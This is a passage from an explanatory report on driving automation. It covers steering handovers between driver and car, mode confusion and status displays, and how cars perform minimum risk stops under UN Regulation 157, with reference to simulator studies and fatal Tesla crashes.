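The right amount of help also depends on who began the handover. *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020) compared handovers begun by the car with those begun by the driver, using 16 drivers in a desktop simulator with a gaming wheel. In each of 12 trials, the car drove itself at up to 70 mph while the driver searched for arrows on a laptop. In half of the trials, a voice then told the driver to take over. In the others, drivers had to take over unprompted once they had completed 280 searches. In both cases, they took the wheel and pressed a button, while cruise control kept managing the speed.

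The researchers tested four ways of handing over the steering:

| Strategy | First 2, 7 or 15 seconds | During the lane change that followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | No help | No help |
| Delayed | Strong lane keeping | No help |
| Delayed-assisted | Strong lane keeping | The wheel resists if a car is in the blind spot |
| Assisted | Help only near the lane markings | The wheel resists if a car is in the blind spot |

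Under strong lane keeping, drivers who had started the handover themselves put 46% more effort into steering than those who had responded to the voice, apparently because they were steering against the motor while the others let it steer. With weak help or none, the two groups hardly differed. The drivers who had started the handover also rated their mental workload slightly higher (4.8 against 4.4 out of 10). Maggi and colleagues conclude that strong guidance suits only handovers started by the system and harms both performance and comfort when the driver starts them. The extra effort supports the first part of this conclusion, but the claim about comfort is weaker because the comfort ratings did not differ significantly.

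Strong guidance also has a drawback in system-initiated handovers when it ends. The delayed strategy provides seven seconds of strong lane keeping and then removes it all at once, so the switch is still abrupt but happens later. Afterwards, half of the drivers who had responded to the voice weaved more in their lane. Maggi and colleagues think these drivers believed the system was still in control. The overall differences in lane position were not significant, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits the mechanism.

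In the doctoral thesis *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority*, Maggi (2022) looked more closely at the system-initiated half of these trials. Strong lane keeping made the car steadier at first but did not prepare drivers for the lane change. Their safety in that maneuver depended on how long they had been back at the wheel. With a car in the blind spot, the crash rate was 47% after 2 seconds, 41% after 7 and 17% after 15. These rates are a poor guide to real roads, because the simulator had no side mirrors and drivers had to infer the other car from the resistance of the wheel. The pattern still suggests that steady lane keeping does not prove a driver is ready. Comfort was lowest after 7 seconds, perhaps because the lane change interrupted drivers who were partway through reorienting themselves.

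Maggi then tried varying the strength of the steering guidance, hoping that uncertainty about who was steering would prompt drivers to do it themselves. In a more realistic simulator, with a full car cab inside a projection dome, 18 drivers took over while the guidance strengthened and weakened in cycles of 3.3, 5 or 10 seconds. The cycle length made no significant difference to how they steered, though the shorter cycles made the car weave a little more. Who had started the handover mattered again. Drivers who had started it themselves steered with steady effort from the beginning. The effort of those who had responded to a demand fell by more than a third in the first few seconds and began to recover only after five or six.

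Maggi therefore recommends a different handover depending on who starts it. When the system starts it, the car should guide strongly for about five seconds and then help only near the lane markings. When the driver starts it, the car should leave the driver free within safe margins and adapt its planned path to the driver's. Following this advice would prevent the commuter's stalemate at the motorway exit.

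### Swerving around a stopped car

Both sets of experiments left out emergencies, in which a gradual transfer might hinder the driver. *Highly Automated Driving* (Van Dintel, 2019), a master's thesis supervised by Abbink and Petermeijer, tested this possibility with 30 drivers in a moving-base simulator. The drivers were travelling at 100 km/h and playing Angry Birds when the system told them to take over because of a stationary car ahead. They had either 5 or 7 seconds to change lanes.

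In the traded version, the system switched off when the driver applied more than 2 Nm to the wheel or pressed the brake beyond 10% of its range. In the shared version, the same inputs put the system into a cooperative mode that guided the driver through the lane change.

Shared control made the manoeuvre smoother. The car's path varied less, its peak sideways acceleration was lower, and it left the collision course earlier. But it also passed closer to the stationary car, and driver and motor worked against each other more when time was short. Van Dintel attributes this to the planned path, which always allowed four seconds for the lane change. With a 5-second warning, drivers reacted after about 2 seconds and had only 3 left, so the motor was still guiding them through the four-second lane change when they reached the obstacle.

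In 600 takeovers, drivers hit the stationary car four times under traded control and once under shared control. Five collisions are too few to show a difference between the two designs. A timing error also gave drivers only 5 seconds of warning in 45 of the 150 traded-control takeovers that should have had 7 seconds, so these were analysed with the 5-second group.

The cooperative mode can also leave a handover unfinished, because it continues until the driver presses a button to end it or pulls a lever to resume automated driving. The measurements stop when the car passes the obstacle, so they cannot show whether drivers who stay in this mode remember that it is on.

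### The debate over sharing and trading

Abbink and de Winter debated shared control in front of students for ten years, and de Winter and colleagues later wrote up the debate. Abbink blames problems of automation such as lost attention and fading skills on trading control between driver and automation instead of sharing it. He argues that drivers who share the steering stay involved and can feel when the system is going wrong. He cites a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been letting the automation steer left the road.

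De Winter replies that such a failure very rarely happens at such a moment, and that shared control brings little benefit the rest of the time. In one simulator study, it reduced drivers' average distance from the middle of a narrow lane by 1.3 centimetres, from 8.7 to 7.4, while their speed rose from 106 to 113 km/h. He also thinks shared control creates its own confusion, because a driver who follows the planned path closely, or holds the wheel loosely, may feel no force and so cannot tell whether the system is on.

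De Winter's best numbers come from a simulator study of emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. Using the study's collision rates, he estimates 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares control with the driver and gives strong guidance, and 228 if it gives weak guidance. This is a good argument for automatic emergency steering, but it has less bearing on handovers, because when the automation steered alone, the steering wheel was disconnected and the driver could not take over.

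The experiments by Maggi and colleagues give some support to de Winter's worry about confusion. Drivers rated their authority over the steering at 5.1 out of 7 on average, and the ratings did not depend on the strategy. They felt mainly in charge even when strong lane keeping was doing much of the steering. But their hands adapted to the guidance even though their ratings did not change, so they may have sensed more than they could report.

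Petermeijer, who takes the middle position, points out that both traded and shared control annoy drivers when the automation is imperfect. On a test track, he and colleagues had a car steer too close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off, while drivers with shared control corrected the path and felt the wheel pull against them. The drivers preferred shared control. He also notes that there is little evidence that having hands on the wheel keeps a driver attentive to the road. He proposes trading control where the road is simple, warnings come early and the car can stop safely by itself, and sharing it where the system's limits are hard to predict. He illustrates this with hypothetical curves.

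The two sides are closer on Level 3 than the debate suggests. Abbink wants shared control for as long as the driver is responsible, but accepts traded control once manufacturers take responsibility while the system is active, so neither side would ask the commuter to keep a hand on the wheel during the film. They still disagree about the few seconds after the takeover demand. In those seconds, the objection about unclear authority applies more to open-ended sharing than to sharing in general, because a fade that finishes within five seconds leaves much less room for confusion than a cooperative mode that lasts until the driver presses a button.

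Regulation 157's ban on automatic continuous assistance would probably rule out a mode like van Dintel's, but the regulation exempts corrective steering that fades out. At 60 km/h, a car travels 83 metres during a five-second fade. That distance is acceptable when the jam has cleared and the road ahead is straight. On a 200-metre exit lane, with a commuter who has already decided to leave, the fade should be much shorter, and the assistance should not pull the car back towards the lane it is leaving.

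## Showing the driver who is driving

When the steering assistance fades out at the end of a gradual handover, the driver has full control of the car but may not know it. A driver who thinks the system is still steering may let go of the wheel. Drivers also make the opposite mistake, pressing a pedal and believing they have taken over while the system is still driving. Both mistakes are forms of mode confusion, and either can continue after the handover that caused it.

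### Why a wrong belief lasts

A driver's wrong belief about who is driving lasts as long as the car's motion seems to fit it and the driver notices no signal that contradicts it. Acting on the belief often keeps the driver from seeing the evidence against it. For example, a driver who thinks the system is on might watch a film instead of checking the instrument panel.

Suppose the commuter is using Level 2 assistance at 80 km/h and switches it off by brushing the brake. A truck 40 metres ahead is doing 70 km/h. With no foot on the accelerator, the car coasts, losing, say, 0.3 m/s every second. After about nine seconds it has closed to 27 metres and matched the truck's speed, about what distance control would have done. The commuter has watched the car slow down behind a truck and now has more reason to trust a system that is off. The commuter discovers that it is off only when the car keeps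 slowing and the gap grows again, or when the truck brakes and the car doesn't.

In the reverse case, the system is on and the driver thinks it is off. Both steer along the lane, so the driver feels little resistance in the wheel and takes each bend as further evidence that the system is off. This is usually the less dangerous error, but it can still surprise the driver when the system steers a different path.

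For a signal to correct the belief, the car has to send it, and the driver has to perceive and understand it, as van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues set out in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025), a report from the Dutch research institute TNO. A signal that gets through can be very effective. The commuter who was 95% sure that Level 3 was on learned almost nothing from a minute of watching the car. Suppose they now look at the steering wheel and see that its lights are off. If the lights are always off when the system is off, and fail on one trip in 1,000 when it is on, the commuter's confidence becomes

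0.95 × 0.001 / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.019.

One glance at the unlit status lights has reduced the commuter's confidence that the system is on from 95% to 2%. But if the commuter has learned that the lights stay off half the time even when the system is on, the probability of seeing them off with the system on is 0.5 instead of 0.001, and their confidence falls only to 90%. An inconsistent status light is therefore almost useless for showing the driver whether the system is on.

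### What drivers got wrong on the road

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 commuters in a modified Volvo XC90 on a highway in Gothenburg, at up to 80 km/h. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 3, a driver hidden in the back seat drove the car, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, and participants said aloud what they were thinking.

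| What happened | Times | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver switched off Level 2 without meaning to | 6 | 3 |
| The driver took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, which required hands on | 11 | 5 |
| The driver kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| The driver was unsure of the mode after leaving Level 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The driver tried to switch on Level 3 when it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 (the paper gives both) |

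The drivers who switched off Level 2 by accident had pressed the brake or held down the accelerator. After a while they noticed from the display that it was off, but they didn't know why, and they switched it off again. One of them guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

The confusion after Level 3 had a different cause. Two of the three drivers had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected to return to it, but the car always switched to manual driving. The BMW that TNO tested did the same, in line with Regulation 157. A driver who expects Level 2 may therefore relax their grip when the car is no longer steering. Changing the rule might not help, because respondents to an earlier survey by Kim and colleagues preferred to go from Level 3 to manual driving.

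The counts for hands are harder to interpret. A driver who lets go at Level 2 may think Level 3 is on or may be testing the car, and one who holds on at Level 3 may simply not trust it. In two of the 11 cases of letting go at Level 2, the hands hovered near the wheel. All 16 drivers were new to the car and had researchers sitting with them. The confusion after Level 3 occurred only at the first takeover request, which suggests that practice helps. But the drivers had only about eight minutes of Level 3 driving in each direction, which gave them little time to become absorbed in something else.

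Even trained drivers can mistakenly believe that the automation is on. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla*, Momen, de Visser and colleagues (2023) recorded people riding together in a 2017 Model X on roads at the United States Air Force Academy, and analysed the conversations of 18 groups, 50 people in all. The drivers had watched a video about Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, practised using it and answered questions about it. When an experimenter asked one driver to switch Autopilot back on, the driver replied, "I thought it was on." The front passenger had also assumed that Autopilot had steered through the bends they had just passed.

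This mistake ended only after a remark from the experimenter. Eight of the groups discussed some problem with the automation, but these included boredom and unclear displays, so the number doesn't measure how common mode confusion is.

The same pattern appeared in a 2020 study of the Tesla Model S by Wilson and colleagues, which the TNO report summarises. Drivers often discovered their mistake from a researcher's prompt or the car's unexpected behaviour rather than from the display. One man noticed that he was having to steer to follow the lane, and only then saw that the large blue Autopilot symbol was missing from the dashboard. If he had been driving alone on a straight road, he would have had neither the need to steer nor a researcher to alert him.

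#### TNO's drives in a BMW

Van der Ploeg and colleagues drove a BMW 740d with Level 2 and Level 3 systems on roads around Düsseldorf. They wanted to find out whether approval authorities could look for causes of mode confusion using SOTIF, a safety standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. They first drew the expected exchanges between driver and car from the owner's manual, then checked them on the road.

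One test driver had just switched on Level 3 in slow traffic when the vehicles ahead sped up and the car issued a takeover request. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the software ignored the pedal because their hands were touching the wheel too lightly for the car to detect a grip. For a moment the driver believed they had taken over while the system was still driving, a problem they solved by gripping the wheel firmly.

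This behaviour follows Regulation 157. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could respond with a spoken instruction to grip the wheel. This is a good remedy because it tells the driver which condition is missing when the problem occurs. The manual also rules out gloves at Level 3, but a driver could still put them on later.

On another drive, the car was approaching roadworks at about 25 km/h when a message appeared that Level 3 was ending soon. The message did not include a time, and the driver took it as an early reminder. Then the takeover alarm came suddenly. The driver was watching the road and responded promptly, but someone reading a phone might have missed the message or assumed that "soon" meant half a minute.

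The team had also misread the manual, expecting the car to switch to hands-free Level 2 driving automatically. The dashboard shows when this mode is ready, and it starts when the driver lets go of the wheel. The change in the display is small, but without it, letting go breaks the rules of the current mode.

The steering wheel lights were inconsistent too. According to the manual, they should glow green in both assisted modes. The team had enabled this option, but the lights came on only for takeover requests, so an unlit wheel could mean either manual or assisted driving.

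These anecdotes come from a team that was looking for problems, so they cannot show how often owners encounter them. But the car was a production model with type approval, and no part was broken in the two Level 3 cases.

### Automation that switches itself on and off

Drivers should find it hardest to keep track of the mode when they haven't chosen it. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, had 31 people steer a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h while occasionally changing a CD. An eye tracker detected when they looked away from the screen. In the "backup" version, the automation started steering after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds. In the "forced" version, the automation normally steered, but stopped after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, to make the driver take part. Many Level 2 cars of the time also returned control to inattentive drivers.

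| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance from the middle of the lane while the driver was steering (median) | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from the middle during the drive (median) | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Participants who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The lane was 5 metres wide, so a car 2 metres wide starts to cross the line when it is 1.5 metres off centre. The forced version led to much larger deviations than the backup version, though its largest deviations did not differ significantly from those in manual driving.

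A coloured bar on the simulated dashboard was green when the automation was on, yellow when it was about to return control, and red when it was off. In the backup version, the bar turned yellow after the driver had been looking at the screen for about three seconds. In the forced version, it turned yellow 0.75 seconds before the automation stopped. Because the automation stopped only when the driver was looking away from the dashboard, this warning appeared out of the driver's view.

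This probably contributed to the poor steering, but it wasn't the only cause. The physical steering wheel was disconnected while the automation steered, so it could be off-centre when control returned. Cabrall and colleagues measured steering, workload and acceptance but did not ask participants who they thought was driving, so we can't tell how many were confused. Still, the experiment shows that designers need to consider where the driver will be looking when the mode changes. If inattention triggers the change, the signal has to be a sound, a vibration or something next to what the driver is looking at.

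### Comparing the remedies

#### Status lights and colours

A status light stays on, so a driver who missed the change can still discover it later. Kim and colleagues tried two displays in the Volvo, one with a large picture of hands on the wheel at Level 2 and the other with a small icon. Drivers let go at Level 2 four times with the large picture and seven times with the small icon, and all three cases of confusion after Level 3 occurred with the small icon. But drivers tried to switch on an unavailable Level 3 16 times with the large picture and only three times with the small icon. The study was not designed to compare the displays, and the numbers are too small to show which is better.

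MEDIATOR, a European research project on handovers, lit the whole cabin so that the driver wouldn't have to look at a particular symbol. *Guidelines safe HMI design* (van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues, 2023) describes a bright amber light for assisted driving, a darker purple for driving in which the person may look away, and no coloured light for manual driving. If the lamps fail at Level 3, the driver wrongly concludes that they are driving, which is the safer mistake. But a driver who returns to manual control has to notice that a light has gone out, which is easy to miss. A brief pulse of light when manual driving begins would help.

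The project's tests give limited support to the design. In a simulator experiment by Muthumani and Wang, 24 people compared lights on the steering wheel, lights on the windscreen and a basic display without either. Two-thirds preferred the steering wheel, but usability scores didn't differ significantly, and preferences don't show whether anyone was less confused. In one road trial, some of the lighting was too faint, although it had been more than bright enough in the laboratory.

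Van Grondelle and colleagues recommend that all brands use the same colours. At present, turquoise means Level 3 in a Mercedes, while green means assisted driving in a BMW. A driver who changes cars could wrongly assume that a similar-looking light means the same thing in both.

#### Sounds at the moment of change

A sound reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere, but it may not be enough. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, drivers failed to notice that they had accidentally switched off the automation, even though the car gave both a sound and a visual cue. Kim and colleagues conclude that adding another kind of signal will not solve the problem by itself.

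A driver may also hear a sound without understanding it. After one of the groups in the Model X encountered a deer, the front passenger recalled a beep but couldn't tell whether the car had detected the animal or was reacting to the driver's braking. If the automation made different sounds when it switched on and off, the driver would at least know which way control had moved. Because a sound is brief, the car also needs a lasting display that the driver can check afterwards.

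#### Spoken and pressed confirmations

Unlike a beep, a spoken confirmation can name the mode. When Level 3 started in TNO's BMW, a voice announced that it was active, and the test driver understood this correctly. Six people who tried an early MEDIATOR prototype, which signalled handovers with strips of light and a head-up display, said they would have liked confirmation that the handover had succeeded. Neither study tested whether a spoken confirmation reduces mistaken beliefs about who is driving.

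They didn't test a pressed confirmation separately either. A press shows that the driver responded, but not that they understood. A single button that switches Level 2 both on and off, as in the Volvo, can also mislead the driver. If a driver wrongly thinks Level 2 is off and presses the button to switch it on, the press switches it off. The driver then wrongly thinks it is on, which is more dangerous. Separate controls for on and off avoid this, because pressing "on" when Level 2 is already on leaves it on.

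#### A panel showing who does what

Drivers can't tell from a mode's name what they have to do. *Novel human-machine interfaces for the management of user-vehicle transitions in automated driving* (Langlois, Burnett and colleagues, 2019) proposes a "Responsibility Panel" for Level 4 cars. The panel shows whether the person or the car must look at the road, brake, accelerate and steer, and who might be liable if something goes wrong. The paper leaves the panel's evaluation to future work.

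Such a panel could show partial control better than a single coloured light does. In the BMW, it could have shown the driver that the car was still controlling acceleration. For a driver who expects Level 2 after a takeover, it would list all four activities as the driver's. But it takes longer to read than a colour, and people may not want it, since MEDIATOR's users preferred information about the automation's status to information about what they should be doing. A designer could show the full panel for a few seconds after each change and then reduce it to a symbol.

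#### A fixed sequence of signals

MEDIATOR's interaction ritual uses the same sequence for every change of control: a signal, an interval, a stronger signal, another interval, and a third signal that coincides with the transfer. The timing and strength vary with the urgency and the driver's condition, but the order doesn't. A driver who has learned the sequence can therefore recognise an unfinished handover, because whoever was driving before is still driving until the third signal comes.

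In the first user test, the six participants didn't understand what to do after the initial wake-up call, so the designers added seat vibration and messages to guide them. Participants in later trials generally said that takeovers were safe and easy to follow and that warnings were timely. Some still couldn't tell how urgent a request was or why the car had made it, and others thought the sequence took too long. These are mostly opinions about the whole interface, so we can't tell from them how the ritual itself affects what drivers believe.

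#### Silence as consent

Hancock (2020), in *Driving Into the Future*, suggests command by negation, an arrangement from aviation. The automation takes command and signals this by voice or symbols, and the driver responds only if they object. This removes the need for an acceptance message, which could be lost.

A designer should never treat silence as consent to drive, because a silent driver may agree, may not have heard, or may be asleep. Silence matters less when the system is taking over, since a driver who missed the announcement keeps steering and the car briefly has two controllers. If the system also took silence as consent when returning control, a sleeping driver would count as having accepted it, and nobody would be driving.

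Nobody has tested the proposal as Hancock describes it, and Hancock doubts there is enough time for it on the road. The backup version in the CD experiment comes fairly close, since the automation took over without asking, though the driver had no way to object. Most participants liked it, but three said they would rather change control themselves. Regulation 157 also rules out the proposal for current Level 3 systems because it requires the driver to switch them on deliberately.

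### Whether a lock can replace a display

Johansson and colleagues concluded in 2017 that a control with a dependable sensor and lock needs no safety requirement on its visual display. A later Volvo study, *Who's in charge?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), provides a partial test. Twenty people drove around the San Francisco Bay Area for about 90 minutes in a car with Level 2 and Level 4 modes. A hidden driver simulated Level 4. In that mode, the steering wheel locked, the instrument display changed and the centre screen offered apps such as YouTube. The participants had received spoken and written explanations of both modes.

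Only two of the 20 drivers correctly judged that they were responsible at Level 2 and the car was responsible at Level 4. Most felt responsible at both levels. Ten said they felt responsible at Level 4 because they were in the driver's seat, and four mentioned that they could switch the system on and off. Novakazi and colleagues report that the locked steering wheel and the system's complete takeover of driving made drivers less sure who had control.

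This is weaker evidence against the 2017 claim than it appears, because a person may know that the car is driving and still feel responsible. The mistake is also fairly harmless at Level 4, where it mainly leads the driver to watch the road unnecessarily.

The more serious error in the study occurred at Level 2. The assistance worked so well that some drivers felt less responsible for driving, and until a warning sounded, many overlooked the icon that meant they should keep their hands on the wheel. A lock cannot help at Level 2 or Level 3, because the driver must be able to steer at any time. The claim is therefore right about what keeps control from changing at the wrong moment, but it does not justify neglecting the display in a car that depends on its driver.

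Designers should set a maximum failure rate for the sensor and the lock, but for the display they should specify what drivers must be able to do, for example that 99 out of 100 can correctly name who is steering within three seconds of a change. The TNO report describes a way to measure this that researchers at SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, have tried. They paused a virtual-reality drive without warning and asked participants which mode the car was in. Testers should hide the display when they ask, because the question may prompt people to check it.

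## What the vehicle does when nobody takes over

A driver may sleep through the lights, chime and seat vibration that warn them to take over, or notice them but be too ill to respond. If the driver still hasn't taken over when the transition phase ends, after ten seconds or more, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually braking to a standstill with the hazard lights on.

The system is still driving, so the handover is not stuck. But the car may stop in a motorway lane, and the driver may wake up while it is stopping and grab the wheel.

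### The manoeuvre, the stopped condition and the failure response

A minimum risk manoeuvre is the action a car takes to reach a minimal risk condition. Karakaya's 2024 doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, compares how the main standards define the two terms. SAE defines the condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In 2021, SAE added the requirement that the car be stationary. A car can meet this definition by stopping on the hard shoulder or in its current lane, so the risk is "minimal" only compared with driving on.

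The automated driving system can perform the manoeuvre only if it still works. For rare breakdowns in which it doesn't, SAE describes a failure mitigation strategy, a simpler function of the vehicle, not the automated driving system, that brings the car to a standstill. Regulation 157, by contrast, defines a minimum risk manoeuvre to cover both stops after a severe failure and stops after the driver has failed to respond.

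A failure response that can only brake would not be much use at high speed. Suppose the steering stays straight while the car slows from 130 km/h at 4.0 m/s², with 0.8 metres to spare on each side of its lane. On a straight road, a car pointing half a degree off the lane's direction drifts 1.4 metres sideways before it stops. In a bend with a radius of 800 metres, it crosses the line after 36 metres, or one second. The failure response therefore also needs some steering, for example from a second computer that stores the last path the main one planned.

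### What Level 3 and Level 4 require

On SAE's scale, the driver of a Level 3 car is responsible for reaching the minimal risk condition when the system cannot continue. The system may be able to stop the car by itself, but SAE doesn't require this. A Level 4 system must be able to stop the car by itself anywhere within its set conditions. Karakaya describes the difference as one of reliability. A Level 3 car might stop by itself when it is next to an empty hard shoulder, but it cannot guarantee a stop in every situation.

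The law is often stricter than SAE's scale of automation levels. United Nations Regulation 157 requires every lane keeping system it covers to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't take over, and Level 3 cars in Japan, such as Honda's, must also stop automatically. Under SAE's definitions alone, a car that stopped steering ten seconds after a takeover request would still count as Level 3.

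Some Level 4 cars are designed to drive themselves for only part of a trip and to prompt a person to take over when that part ends. If nobody responds, the car has to stop by itself. SAE also allows designers of Level 4 systems to prevent the person from taking over if this reduces the risk of a crash, but it doesn't specify when that would be justified. In the European Union, these vehicles have had separate approval rules since 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*.

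### How a stop under Regulation 157 proceeds

The table shows a stop from 130 km/h if the car brakes at a constant 4.0 m/s², the usual limit.

| Time since braking began | Speed | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 130 km/h | 0 m |
| 3 s | 87 km/h | 90 m |
| 5 s | 58 km/h | 131 m |
| 7 s | 29 km/h | 155 m |
| 9 s | 0 km/h | 163 m |

The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre begins. The manoeuvre ends only when the car has stopped or the driver has switched the system off. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off, but the hazard lights keep flashing until somebody turns them off. The car must not move away without a manual input, and the driver cannot use the system again until they have switched the engine off and on.

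The last rule stops a tired driver from waking up, pressing the button and going back to sleep. It also means a driver who wakes in a motorway lane has to drive away manually. Accelerating from a standstill to 100 km/h at 2.5 m/s² takes 11 seconds and 154 metres, in a lane where other cars may be arriving at 130 km/h.

When the system switches off at standstill, the software no longer records it as driving, even though the person in the driver's seat may still be asleep. This would be an unfair transition in a moving car. Nobody needs to steer a stationary car that cannot roll away, so the unfairness does little harm until the driver touches the accelerator.

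#### Choosing where to stop

Regulation 157 lists an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the area beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane as possible places to stop. The regulation does not require systems to be able to change lanes, and a car that cannot do so will usually have to stop in its own lane. Systems that can change lanes have the letters LC in their approval mark.

To change lanes during the manoeuvre, the system switches on the indicator, suspends lane keeping, crosses the line, resumes lane keeping in the new lane and switches the indicator off. This sequence can fail in several ways. For example, if another vehicle closes the gap, the system may have to return to its original lane and either try again or stop there. Designers should limit the number of attempts, because the car slows down while it looks for a gap, which makes each attempt to merge with faster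 traffic harder than the last.

### The danger of the stop itself

Braking on a motorway puts the traffic behind at risk. Suppose the commuter's car and the one behind it are both doing 130 km/h, and the following driver brakes two seconds after the commuter's car does. The table shows how much the gap between them shrinks.

| Braking of the commuter's car | Braking of the car behind | Gap lost |
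| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 72 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m |

A driver following 1.5 seconds behind has a gap of only 54 metres, so in the first case the cars collide. Braking half as hard nearly removes this problem, but the commuter's car then takes 18 seconds and 326 metres to stop. That is fine on a clear road but too far if a load lying 200 metres ahead triggered the takeover demand.

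Once the car has stopped, the risk depends on how many vehicles have to avoid it. Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour use the lane and one driver in 10,000 fails to notice a stopped car in time. The chance of a collision is about 2% after ten minutes, when 200 vehicles have arrived, and about 11% after an hour. If the risk on the hard shoulder is a tenth as high, stopping there for ten minutes carries a risk of about 0.2%, so moving over is worthwhile as long as the lane change adds less than 1.8 percentage points.

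These figures are made up, but they show why the best place to stop can differ between two cars on the same road. On a three-lane motorway, a car in the slow lane needs one lane change to reach the shoulder, while a car in the fast lane needs three. If each lane change takes six seconds, the gentle 18-second stop leaves just enough time for three, but the 9-second stop leaves time for only one. In a traffic jam, staying in the lane is much less dangerous because the following drivers are already slow. At 60 km/h, the car also needs only about 4 seconds and 35 metres to stop at 4.0 m/s².

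#### Two Teslas that stopped on American freeways

Two fatal crashes show the danger of stopping in a live lane, although nobody outside Tesla can yet say why either car had stopped. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes both. On 6 October 2025, at about 9.25 pm, a 2020 Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. On 31 October, just after 3 am, another 2020 Model 3 was stationary on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, when a Ford F-350 pickup struck it across the whole rear. Both Tesla drivers died.

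In Florida, the driver of an articulated truck tried to avoid a stopped Tesla but clipped its back and pushed it into the side of a second truck, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. The highway patrol did not know why the car had stopped in a lane with a 65 mph (105 km/h) limit. Electrek linked the crash to a report Tesla filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The match looks sound because the place, model, month and fatal outcome agree, and the recorded times are within minutes of each other.

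Tesla's reports on both crashes list the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car as stationary. But Tesla redacted the account of the crash, the software version and the field showing whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. The public file on the Florida crash doesn't show whether the driver was using Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving. Tesla did not respond to Gizmodo's questions for *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*.

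Electrek suggests that the Florida car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a known problem with Teslas, or that the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car still. Another possibility is that the software stopped the car on purpose because the driver had not responded. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, such as better obstacle detection or a better choice of stopping place. Both cars had Level 2 assistance, so the drivers were responsible throughout, and neither crash is evidence about how well a Level 3 fallback works. The crashes do show how little time following traffic may have to react at night.

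Following drivers may also be relying on automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a crash on Interstate 10 in Texas in which a Ford with partial automation hit a Honda that was stationary in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The weather was clear, the road was lit, and a driver ahead of the Ford had come upon the same stopped car. Another Ford with partial automation hit stopped vehicles in Philadelphia. The NTSB blamed that crash on a possible combination of substance use, disengagement from driving and speeding. The driver was doing 72 mph (116 km/h) in a 45 mph (72 km/h) zone. At the speed limit, the collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact.

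A designer therefore shouldn't assume that the driver behind the stopping car is paying attention. Hazard lights help only if that driver is looking, or if their car's sensors recognise a stationary vehicle.

### Why drivers interrupt the stop

Karakaya carried out four studies of what happens when a person can intervene during the manoeuvre. Each dealt with a different part of the problem:

1. In a video survey, participants rated several minimum risk manoeuvres, to find out whether what drivers want conflicts with what automated cars do.
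2. The second study examined control authority, testing whether allowing or blocking driver interventions reduces the risk of a collision.
3. The third developed and tested a contact-analogue head-up display, which makes its symbols appear to lie on the road ahead, to help drivers decide whether to act and how.
4. The last took the position of people driving manually around the automated car and assessed how well they could control the situation when it performed the manoeuvre.

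Across the four studies, Karakaya found a mismatch between the manoeuvres drivers prefer and the ones automated cars perform, and concluded that this mismatch is the main reason drivers intervene. A clearer message that the car is stopping could help drivers who are startled or confused, but a driver who understands the message may still want to do something else. For example, if a broken-down truck is ahead and the left lane is empty, many people would rather go round the truck than stop behind it.

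A preference expressed while watching a video is weak evidence of what someone would do in a moving car, because the viewer faces no risk. The survey is more useful for explaining why people intervene than for predicting how often they will. The later studies include what a video leaves out, such as other drivers, who have to deal with the result of a handover they never agreed to take part in.

Karakaya concludes that targeted measures can reduce the risk of a collision under certain circumstances, for example by supporting the driver's decision according to the traffic in the neighbouring lanes. This favours adapting the help to the situation over always blocking the driver or always yielding control to them.

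### Whether to block a late intervention

The standards differ on whether the system may block a driver who tries to take over. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, whose levels of automation influenced SAE's, lets the driver override the minimum risk manoeuvre by steering, braking, accelerating or using a switch. SAE allows a Level 4 system to refuse the driver's attempt to take over. Regulation 157 generally lets the driver take over but allows the system to suppress an input that would create an imminent risk of collision.

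The argument for blocking is strongest when the driver has just woken up. Suppose the braking wakes the commuter after five seconds, when the car is doing 58 km/h. They grab the wheel to steady themselves and look at the road. Under Regulation 157, an attentive grip is enough to switch the system off during the manoeuvre, so the car stops braking. The commuter is then driving at less than half the speed of the traffic behind. Getting back up to 110 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about seven seconds. A car 100 metres back, doing 130 km/h, would reach them in five seconds if neither driver changed speed.

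A seizure is a worse case because the driver may grip the wheel and press the accelerator involuntarily. A car that checked only the controls would treat this as a takeover.

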